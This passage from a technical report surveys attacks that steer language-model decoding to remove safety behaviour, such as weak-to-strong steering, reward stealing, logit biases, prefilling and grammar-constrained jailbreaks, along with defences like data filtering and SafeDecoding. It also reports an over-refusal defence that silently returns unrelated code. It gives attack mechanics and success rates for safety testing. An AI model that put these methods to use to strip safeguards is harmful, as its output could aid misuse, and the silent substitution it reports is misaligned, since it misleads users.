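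Harmless queries also drew more harmful responses. On one dataset, the rate rose from 5% to 24%, as measured by Llama Guard. Zhou and colleagues explain that the reversed model sometimes starts a response with a few harmful tokens, which then become part of the input and make the rest of the response harmful.

Raising the steering strength first increased harm and then reduced it, so a test at one strength can miss the worst case. The two models can also come from different families. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, and the pretrained Llama 1 became slightly more harmful when the researchers steered it away from the aligned Llama 2 (33.5%) than from its own aligned version (32.0%). One developer's safety training can therefore make another developer's pretrained model more harmful, so a release assessment has to consider every published model with the same vocabulary.

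To test whether stronger alignment backfires more, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of aligned models from a single starting model, with seven levels of safety, and reversed each one. Over most of the range, safer models became more harmful after reversal, and the reversed models were even more harmful than models trained directly to be unsafe. But at the strongest level of alignment, the reversed models tended to write brief responses with little harmful content, and the directly trained models were far more harmful. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the per-token approximation is too crude at that level. The trend in the worked example is therefore a reasonable guide to how a response opens, but not to how harmful the whole response is.

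### Steering a large model with two small ones

Weak-to-strong steering applies a difference between small models to a large one. Zhao and colleagues multiply the large aligned model's probability for each token by the ratio between a small unsafe model and a small safe one:

p_steered = p_large × (p_small-unsafe ÷ p_small-safe)^strength ÷ Z

This is proxy-tuning with a harmful expert. The adversary has to remove the safety training from only the small model, which takes much less compute than retraining the large one. The large model supplies most of the knowledge and fluency.

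The attack's success depends heavily on how unsafe the small unsafe model is. Suppose the large model complies with probability 0.01 and the small safe model with probability 0.05. If the small unsafe model complies with probability 0.95, the ratio of the unsafe small model's probabilities to the safe one's multiplies the large model's weight for complying by 19 and divides its weight for refusing by 19. After rescaling, the large model complies with probability 0.78. If the small unsafe model is only pretrained and complies with probability 0.60, the large model complies with probability 0.22.

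In experiments on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, steering with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer harmful questions raised the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 0.2% to 99.2%. The rate reached only 35.7% when the steering model was the ordinary pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, but 74.0% with a fine-tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters.

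| Target model | Attack success rate without steering | With steering by a fine-tuned unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100.0% |

Zhao and colleagues present these results as showing a vulnerability shared by five models, but most of the evidence comes from Llama 2. Vicuna and InternLM had little safety for the attack to remove, at least by this measure.

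The measure is generous because it counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm of a random 30% of responses from 1 to 5. Changing only the sampling temperature of the 70-billion-parameter model gave a success rate of 80.3% but an average rating of 1.75, so many of those successes were probably harmless or incoherent. Steering with the pretrained model gave a success rate of 35.7% but an average rating of 3.36, which requires at least 59% of the rated responses to have scored above 1. The phrase list therefore seems to have counted many harmful answers as refusals in that test, and 35.7% may be too low.

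The small unsafe model on its own is a better baseline than the untouched large model, since the adversary already has it. The small model answered 96.5% of the AdvBench instructions, with an average rating of 3.47 on a five-point scale. The steered 70-billion-parameter model averaged 4.07, a gain of about 0.6 points. Its wording overlapped only modestly with the small model's, which suggests that the large model contributed content of its own. Neither the phrase list nor the rating establishes that the answers were technically correct, which is what matters most for dangerous technical subjects.

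Zhao and colleagues tried one defence, training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 further to make a set of harmful answers less likely. This barely affected the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems. It cut the success rate of attacks that change sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points, but cut that of weak-to-strong steering by only 5 to 10. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 20%, which does not match the results for weak-to-strong steering. The defence probably had little effect on steering because it changes only the large model, while the correction comes from the two small ones.

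### Whether steering adds to fine-tuning

Anyone who can run these attacks has the weights and could fine-tune the target model instead. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on 13-billion-parameter models. For Llama 2 on AdvBench, fine-tuning succeeded 93.7% of the time and steering 99.4%, and the two methods got nearly equal scores from an automatic harm scorer. For Vicuna, fine-tuning produced slightly more harmful answers on the same test. Steering is therefore roughly as damaging as fine-tuning, at least for models of this size.

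These attacks take less computation than fine-tuning the large model, because the adversary never has to train it. Running two 7-billion-parameter models beside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the computation for each query. Emulated disalignment needs no training at all. However, fine-tuning also takes less computation with methods that update only a small part of a model, which reduces the advantage of these attacks. The advantage is largest for models that an adversary has the hardware to run but not to train.

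The objection means that fine-tuning belongs in the same assessment as steering. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might, to increase its capability in biology and cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both domains. OpenAI also found that at least one other open model came close to the fine-tuned model on most biology tests. Fine-tuning gives a useful estimate of the worst case, but steering should still have its own test, because it sometimes produced more harmful output than direct training in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

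### Newer models and reward stealing

Both attacks need full next-token distributions and a shared vocabulary. Open weights supply the distributions, and models from the same family usually share a vocabulary. Some commercial interfaces also reveal log probabilities, but what an outsider can do with them is a separate question. The age of the tested models is a more serious limit, since Llama 2 dates from 2023.

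*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) treats the large model and the small unsafe model as two forecasters and derives a family of rules for combining their predictions, which includes weak-to-strong steering. A defence against one of these rules may therefore fail against others.

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, removed the need for a matched pair. They estimated a safety reward from an aligned model's responses to harmful requests, then reversed its sign to steer other models. A reward learned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also worked against models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They also recovered a usable reward by comparing two aligned models, one stricter than the other. These results suggest that an adversary can learn enough about a model's training from its safe behaviour to build a guide, even if the developer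 never publishes a pretrained version.

The same study reran the two older attacks on models released in 2024. Each cell below gives the success rate on AdvBench, followed by the average severity. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, and a GPT model rated severity from 1 to 5.

| Target model | Emulated disalignment | Weak-to-strong steering | Reward stealing |
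|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% / 2.64 | 82.1% / 2.41 | 85.2% / 3.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.9% / 1.77 | 82.7% / 1.95 | 86.2% / 2.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.3% / 1.10 | 18.8% / 1.08 | 48.5% / 1.24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.8% / 1.12 | 5.7% / 1.07 | 26.5% / 1.15 |

The older attacks still worked well on Llama 3.1 but poorly on the larger Qwen and Gemma models. The low figures are better read as minimums and don't show that those models are safe, because Qian and colleagues had a competing method to promote and little reason to tune the older ones.

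Reward stealing looks weaker when measured by severity than by success rate. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it succeeded in 48.5% of cases, but the average severity was 1.24. If the ratings were whole numbers, at most 24% of the responses could have scored above the minimum, so at least half of the successes contained no harm that the judge recognised. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 3.01, which suggests substantial harm.

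Qian and colleagues also tried defences that act during generation, such as filtering out unnatural text or restricting the choice of tokens. The attack stayed effective unless the restriction was severe. An adversary running open weights can leave such defences out.

### Withholding the pretrained version

One defence is to publish the aligned model without its pretrained base, which gives an adversary a less convenient starting point. OpenAI released gpt-oss this way in August 2025.

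VentureBeat (2025) reported that less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b without its base version, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published an approximation of that base model. Morris used ordinary web text to train a number of parameters equal to about 0.3% of the model's total. The resulting model continued text freely and gave answers that the released model would refuse, but it sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant when the input was formatted as a conversation. Morris said the work had recovered the pretrained model's distribution "with some error", but not its weights.

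Morris did not test how well the approximation works as half of a steering pair, but the case does show that withholding the pretrained version hinders an adversary only slightly. Pairing models across families and reward stealing weaken this defence further, because they do not require the developer's own pretrained model. A tester should assume that some unsafe counterpart is available and measure the harm it could add.

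### Safeguards added after pretraining

Other defences try to make an aligned model hard to alter. Developers apply them after pretraining, when the model has already learned whatever was in the data. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Without an attack, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time, but simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised the rate to between 16% and 97%. The paper proposes a stronger training method that lowered the rates under attack in every setting, but no defence brought them down to the level without an attack. It concludes that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

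The general steering rule can only move probability between continuations to which the models already assign some probability. Reversing a model's learned habit of refusal can therefore expose dangerous facts that the model has learned. If neither the base model nor the guide has learned those facts, the combined system may comply but still give a useless answer.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

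The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their filter searched for specialist terms, and in one version a classifier then reviewed the documents containing them. The filtering took less than 1% of total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used questions about related but harmless biology.

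The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

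O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands. The researchers expect suitable data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with the harmful parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model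 knew after pretraining, not how hard it would be for an adversary to teach it medicine afterward.

Rathi and Radford found that, in their setting, refusal training worked better on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one. This contradicts the objection that filtering could weaken refusals because a model may need to know about a danger to recognise and refuse requests about it.

Restoring the knowledge can take very little fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the stand-in. They measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained on filtered documents needed only 0.10 million tokens. The requirement rose to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much, when they added training steps at regular intervals throughout pretraining that made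 the model worse at predicting medical text.

| Model size | Fine-tuning tokens needed after filtering alone | After filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The trend favours larger models, but the amounts are tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the largest model saw in pretraining. The contrast with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* comes at least partly from how recovery was measured. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about their content. On medical question sets, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered ones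 until the end of the fine-tuning runs, although their advantage over token filtering disappeared. A tester should therefore measure recovery on the tasks that would enable harm, as well as on text prediction.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, and that the open version of the protein model ESM3 excludes many viral proteins. When that study began, it was still unclear whether filtering would be as durable in such models as it had been in language models.

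Filtering also leaves a model able to use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and their filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with the abstracts. A guide that has the missing knowledge might supply it similarly, token by token. The filtering experiments did not test steering by a second model, so a developer who relies on filtering should test it separately.

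Filtering training data also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. AdvBench includes requests for threats, profanity and discriminatory text as well as requests for dangerous technical help. A model without dangerous knowledge could therefore still show a high attack success rate after steering, so testers have to report results for the two kinds of request separately to show whether the filtering worked.

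## Testing the controls that an interface exposes

Customers can use a closed-weight model only through the provider's API (application programming interface). Many APIs let them read or change part of the next-token distribution, because developers need these controls to build reliable software. An outsider can use the same controls to steer the model's output as a guide would.

### How each control can steer a response

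Some APIs return the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position. An outside program can rescore those tokens and pick a different one, much as weak-to-strong steering does with the full distribution. The program doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it can only pick tokens that the API returns.

A token bias is a number that the API adds to the logit of a token the caller names. It applies the general steering rule with scores that the caller sets by hand. In OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion*, biases range from −100 to 100, and the extremes should ban or force a token. A bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about 10^43. *DeAL* (2024), a paper on steering models as they generate text, warned that even this limited access would open an attack surface.

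Biases can also overpower an operator's guide. The system adds both to the same logits, so only their sizes matter, not their order. A guide with capped scores might shift one token relative to another by at most 5, which a bias of 100 cancels. A hard block is safe from this because it sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which no finite bias can offset.

Some providers let the caller prefill a response by writing its opening words, which the model then continues. Prefilling works like a steering model that gives each chosen token a probability of 1 and then switches off. Where safety alignment is shallow, prefilling replaces the tokens that safety training changed most.

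Researchers first studied this kind of control on open-weight models. In *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) forced a model to produce particular tokens at a few positions. The preprint, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023), reports that a separate model judged 69% to 91% of the responses harmful across four open models. When the prompt only asked for a compliant opening, the range was 24% to 87%. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and the method needs the weights, but an API that accepts prefilled openings gives every customer part of the same control.

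The caller may also require an output format, such as valid JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or source code in a given language. This is useful to honest developers, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists invalid syntax, missing fields and repeated requests among the problems that a guaranteed format solves. But a required format also acts as a hard guide that the caller chooses.

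### What five log probabilities can reveal

Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API with a small add-on that steered the response using only the top five log probabilities at each position. On AdvBench requests, the average harm score, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 1.02 to 4.19 out of 5. The best competing attack, which rewrites the prompt, reached 2.52. With the add-on, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only to 2.52. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because the harmful content comes from the target's own knowledge. In their tests on open models, the add-on produced mostly gibberish without the target's probabilities.

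The score of 4.19 probably overstates the harm. Wang and colleagues note that such judges give high marks to responses that merely agree to help, so they designed a stricter score that rewards usable information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on that score rose from 0.06 to 3.19. Two of the researchers also rated 120 responses by hand. The stricter score agreed with their ratings (Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.56). Kappa for the ordinary harm score was only 0.20.

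The attack works because refusal training leaves harmful continuations close to the top of the distribution. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens in a set of harmful answers were among the model's top five next-token predictions. This figure includes punctuation and common words, and each prediction was conditioned on the preceding harmful text. The remaining tokens may include the technical details that matter most. Testers can also run the measurement on harmless answers to see how much of the figure is ordinary predictability.

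Returning fewer log probabilities reduces the harm but does not prevent it. On Llama 3 8B, the stricter score was 0.39 without an attack, 2.21 when the add-on could read log probabilities for five tokens, and 3.05 when it could read them for the whole vocabulary. On a version of the model hardened with circuit breaking, the five-token attack scored only 0.75.

Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, and users report that several of them return no log probabilities. The result therefore shows what one exposed control made possible in 2025, but a tester cannot use it to estimate the risk from a current model.

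### How a required format removes a refusal

Grammar-constrained decoding is the usual way to enforce a format. A grammar is a set of rules that defines every valid output. At each position, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then renormalises, dividing each remaining probability by their total, M:

p_format(token) = p(token) ÷ M for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

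Suppose a model receives a request for malicious code and its first token can begin a refusal in plain English (probability 0.90), the requested code (0.08), or harmless code (0.02). If the format permits only code, the probability of a refusal token drops to zero, and M, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is 0.10. The token that begins the requested code then has a probability of 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.80.

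| Model and format | Refusal | Requested code | Harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no format | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Original model, code only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Stronger refusal training, no format | 0.990 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Stronger refusal training, code only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Training to prefer harmless code, code only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Original model, code or refusal | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

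Stronger refusal training makes the model ten times less likely to write the requested code when there is no format, but has no effect under the code-only format. The outcome there depends only on the ratio between the requested code and harmless code, which stays at four to one when training only raises the probability of a refusal. In the example, it does help if the operator permits a refusal within the format, or if the developer trains the model to prefer harmless code.

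M may also be useful as a warning sign. The KL divergence of the constrained distribution from the unconstrained one is −ln M, which is 2.3 for the original model and 4.6 after stronger refusal training. An operator can record this value at the start of each response. A large value means the format has removed most of what the model was likely to write. That may only have been a friendly introduction, so a tester has to compare the values for harmful and harmless requests before relying on them.

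### A test on malicious code

Zhang, Lu and Li tested this effect on ten models in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026). Five models ran locally and five behind commercial APIs. The researchers took 502 requests for malicious code from two benchmarks and sent each request twice, once without a format and once with the standard grammar of a programming language. Earlier attacks of this type needed a grammar written for the harmful request, but this attack used an ordinary one.

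A judge model scored each response separately on whether it was harmful and whether the code fulfilled the request. The figures below are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Models | Harmful, no format | Harmful, code grammar | Did what was asked, no format | Did what was asked, code grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five API models | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |
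| GPT-5 (API) | 32.0% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (API) | 20.3% | 83.4% | 10.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (local) | 54.5% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 32.9% |

The API models refused more often at the start, so their refusal rates had more room to fall. For Llama 3 8B, the grammar produced more responses that the judge rated harmful but slightly fewer that met the request. On a sample of 100 responses, the judge agreed with human raters 87% of the time on harm and 85% on function. Errors of that size cannot explain a rise of 45 percentage points, but they could account for the small drop in Llama's last column. The judge only read the code, so the scores do not establish that the programs would run.

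GPT-5 often responded to the grammar with a placeholder that did nothing. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude that placeholder, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 on one benchmark rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. A caller can easily rule out a safe response that always takes the same form. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 for shutdown on December 11, 2026, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment on its successors.

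As a defence, Zhang, Lu and Li trained three of the local models to prefer a refusal when they could write one, and otherwise varied, harmless code unrelated to the request. They compared this method with refusal training on the same harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful under the grammar, original | After refusal training | After harmless-code training | Ordinary coding problems solved, original and after harmless-code training |
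|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% and 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% and 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% and 46.9% |

Refusal training barely helped the first model, as expected from the worked example, but it nearly halved the rate for the second. The training must therefore have done more than make refusals more likely, perhaps because it also trained the models against harmful code directly.

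The researchers then ran an adaptive attack, in which another model revised the grammar up to ten times to exclude the harmless code in earlier responses. The success rate stayed between 4% and 13%. However, the researchers scored only the response from the final round, while a real adversary would keep the best of the ten. If each round succeeded 8% of the time and the rounds were independent, at least one would succeed 57% of the time. Real rounds are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a tester should count the attack on a request as successful if any round succeeds.

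The defence also has a drawback that the coding benchmarks do not measure. If the model mistakes legitimate security work for an attack, it gives the user an unrelated program with no explanation, and an automated pipeline might run that program. A search for refusal phrases will miss this kind of over-refusal.

### What providers allow in late 2026

As of October 2026, OpenAI's reference lists the widest choice of controls. A caller can request up to 20 log probabilities at each position, set token biases, require a JSON format and supply a grammar for the input to a custom tool. However, OpenAI notes that support varies by model, especially among newer reasoning models. According to an error message quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support log probabilities. An independent set of notes, *OpenAI chat completions*, lists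 token biases among the settings that reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject.

Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling, which it once recommended in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to skip introductions, enforce formats and keep a character consistent. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), by the software company Agno, dates the change to Claude 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models reject prefilled openings, forced tool calls and certain sampling values. They still support required formats for most customers.

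In July 2025, Google introduced log probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that they had stopped working that day for two preview models. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer models did not. These reports do not show whether Google removed log probabilities for security reasons.

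| Provider | Callers can use | The API rejects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 log probabilities and token biases, on models that support them; JSON formats; grammars for custom tools | Log probabilities and token biases on some reasoning models |
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | JSON formats; fixed formats for tool inputs | Prefilled openings; forced tool calls; certain sampling values |
| Google | Log probabilities on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Log probabilities on Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash |

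Documentation is therefore only a starting point. A tester has to send each setting to the exact model and platform under review and check that it changes the output, since some APIs may accept a setting and ignore it. The tester also needs to repeat the check after updates, because a provider can add or remove a control without changing the model's name.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

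Removing log probabilities stops attacks that read them directly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise expect such attacks to weaken where an API hides these values, in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. A caller can still estimate a probability by drawing many responses, and OpenAI allows up to 128 per request. But a token with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in 1,000 draws, so estimating rare tokens is expensive and easier for the operator to notice.

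Honest users lose a good deal when providers withhold log probabilities. Dong recommends them for debugging and building more reliable applications, and in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, one user describes nearly a year of projects disrupted by on-and-off access. Outside safety testers also lose the data they need to compute KL divergence or the refusal gap. Providers could instead limit the number of requests, but the limit can be too tight to be useful. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reached Google's daily limit after three calls. A better compromise might be to reserve log probabilities for vetted organisations, as Anthropic already does with access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

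For token biases, an operator can use the refusal gap to choose a cap. With a cap of 5, a caller can raise the complying tokens by 5 and lower the refusing ones by 5, which closes a gap of up to 10. That is less than the median gap of 12.7 that Li and Liu measured for a small Llama model, but it would make a complying opening more likely than a refusing one on any prompt with a gap below 10. The biases also apply at every later position, so the operator has to test complete responses. A cap of 5 prevents developers from banning a word outright, since it lowers a token's probability from 50% only to about 0.7%.

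Removing prefilled openings disrupts legitimate users less, because instructions and required formats meet most of their needs. But required formats need the same scrutiny. A grammar that requires particular opening words has the same effect as a prefilled opening, so blocking only one of them leaves much of the risk in place.

Every format should allow a refusal. OpenAI provides a separate refusal field in its messages. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a response can end with a "refusal" stop reason when the company's safety classifiers intervene. Honest developers need a few lines of code to handle a response that does not match their format. A classifier can refuse even when the model cannot write a refusal, but it fails if it misses the harm. A refusal field helps only if the model can use it while the format constraint is active, so the tester should check this with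 every type of format, including grammars for tools.

Checking the finished output covers all four controls at once, because the check doesn't depend on how the caller steered the response. A guard model on the output adds delay and sometimes blocks harmless text, and it needs testing on code and JSON as well as prose. OpenAI's reference includes moderation that can block inputs and outputs, but only if the caller requests it. This option protects honest developers from their own users, but a malicious developer can leave it off, so the provider needs a check that the caller cannot disable.

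## Testing safety guides that reweight tokens

Operators can use the same kind of reweighting to make a model safer. A safety guide raises the probability of a refusal when a request is harmful. The operator runs the guide, so an adversary normally controls only the prompt and, on some systems, the opening of the response. Because the guide acts on every request, it can cause needless refusals or prevent a refusal that the base model would have given on its own.

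### SafeDecoding step by step

When a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) succeeds, words such as "Sorry" usually remain among the model's most likely first tokens. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a guide that makes these words more likely. They first made an expert, a copy of the base model with stronger safety training, by fine-tuning it on refusals. To collect the refusals, they had the base model answer 32 harmful questions and used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that refused.

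During generation, both models read the same text and rank the possible next tokens. The system takes the top k tokens from each ranking and increases k until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. The next token has to come from this shared pool, in which each token gets the value

value(token) = p_base(token) + strength × (p_expert(token) − p_base(token))

The system steers only the first two tokens, at a strength of 3, and the base model generates the rest without steering. Steering every token would require more computation and make the responses too cautious.

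This rule adds probabilities, whereas the general steering rule multiplies them. At strength 1, the values are the expert's probabilities. Above 1, they exaggerate the difference between the models. For example, if the base model refuses a disguised harmful request with probability 0.05 and the expert refuses it with probability 0.35, either model alone would probably comply. At strength 3, the value of refusing is 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 = 0.95, so the system refuses. The method depends on this exaggeration because Xu and colleagues found the expert alone inadequate against jailbreaks.

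The tests used six jailbreaks and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. On Vicuna 7B, an early open model with weak safety training, success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. On Llama 2 7B, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Scores on a general benchmark dropped by 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2, and generation took 3–7% longer.

### What later designs change

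SafeDecoding needs an expert as large as the base model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, replaced it with two small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned for safety. The system adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits, as DExperts does, but the strength varies from token to token:

strength = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

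Here, t is the token's position, and d is the total difference between the two small models' probabilities for a list of refusal words. At the first token, the strength is about 1 when d is 0.01 and 9.5 when d is 0.30. Ordinary requests should therefore pass almost unchanged.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) used a single small expert, trained to resume refusing after a harmful opening, that also drafts tokens to speed up generation. For every seven tokens of output, the system computes a match ratio, the share of tokens that the small model drafted and the combined distribution accepted. While the ratio is high, the system steers at low strength and draws only from tokens on both models' top lists. When the ratio falls, it raises the strength and draws from the union of the lists, so a refusing token needs to be on only one of them.

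*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first runs a classifier on the base model's internal activations. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal, and a safety-tuned copy of the base model answers those that look harmless. For uncertain requests, the system compares the two models' probabilities at each token. It averages them if they are similar and takes the safety-tuned copy's most likely token if they diverge.

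All of these methods need models with a shared vocabulary. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) removed that requirement by converting the guide's top 50 tokens to text and then into the base model's tokens. When the two models come from different families, about 12% of the guide's tokens split into several pieces, and the default version drops them. The system steers six tokens in each of three drafts, the base model completes the drafts, and a small judge model picks the safest.

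| Design | Guide | Tokens the system can choose | When the guide acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Safety-tuned copy of the base model | Those near the top of both lists | First two tokens, at fixed strength |
| SecDecoding | Difference between two small models | The whole vocabulary | Most strongly at the start and when the small models disagree |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | One small model trained for deep refusal | Shared pool, or the union when the match ratio is low | Throughout, with the strength reviewed every seven tokens |
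| SafeThinker | Safety-tuned copy of the base model | Shared pool, or only the expert's first choice | At every token of uncertain requests |
| AlignBeam | Safety-aligned model from any family | The guide's top 50, after translation | First six tokens by default |

### A shared pool without the refusal

The shared pool works when a refusing token ranks fairly high on both lists, but a successful attack can push it far down the base model's list. Suppose the expert ranks the token first but the base model ranks it 60th. If five ordinary words such as "The" and "To" appear on both lists by k = 40, the search stops there and the refusing token never enters the pool. The system then cannot choose it at any steering strength, even if the expert gave it a probability of 0.9.

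Fang and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to give the expert full control when the models diverge. Wang, Zhu and Cheng avoid it by using a union, and AlignBeam avoids it by drawing every candidate from the guide's list. Each remedy also gives the guide more influence over responses to harmless requests.

A tester can detect the problem by recording how much of the expert's probability falls inside the pool, which is at most 0.1 in the example. A low value on a harmful request means the system has discarded most of what the expert would write, even if the response happens to be safe.

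### Guides that stop too soon

Xu and colleagues saw the model refuse a harmful request and then agree to it in 31 of 250 responses, or about 12%. The guide had stopped after two tokens, and the base model wrote the rest without it. A test that searches for refusal phrases would count all 31 responses as safe.

Steering more tokens can help, but the number needed depends on the base model. With six steered tokens, the mathematics model that Chawla and colleagues tested also refused and then answered, so they extended the steering to 20. On an unaligned Llama 3.1 8B, steering three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench from 30% to 93%, and going beyond six added only about four percentage points on a combined test.

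It also depends on the guide. Wang, Zhu and Cheng prefilled responses with harmful text and measured how often the models' continuations were also harmful.

| Base model and defence | After 10 harmful tokens | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no guide | 33.0% | 34.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 3.6% | 5.8% | 9.7% |
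| Vicuna 7B, no guide | 68.2% | 68.8% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, SafeDecoding | 64.6% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Vicuna 7B, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 10.9% | 10.3% | 14.6% |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because its expert had learned to refuse only at the start of a response. The newer method's small expert had learned to recover from harmful openings, and it kept steering throughout the response.

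SecDecoding's strength also fades by design, falling from 9.5 at the first token to about 0.5 at the 61st when d is 0.30. A tester should therefore include cases where harmful content begins late, for example after a long, harmless introduction.

### Guides weaker than the base model

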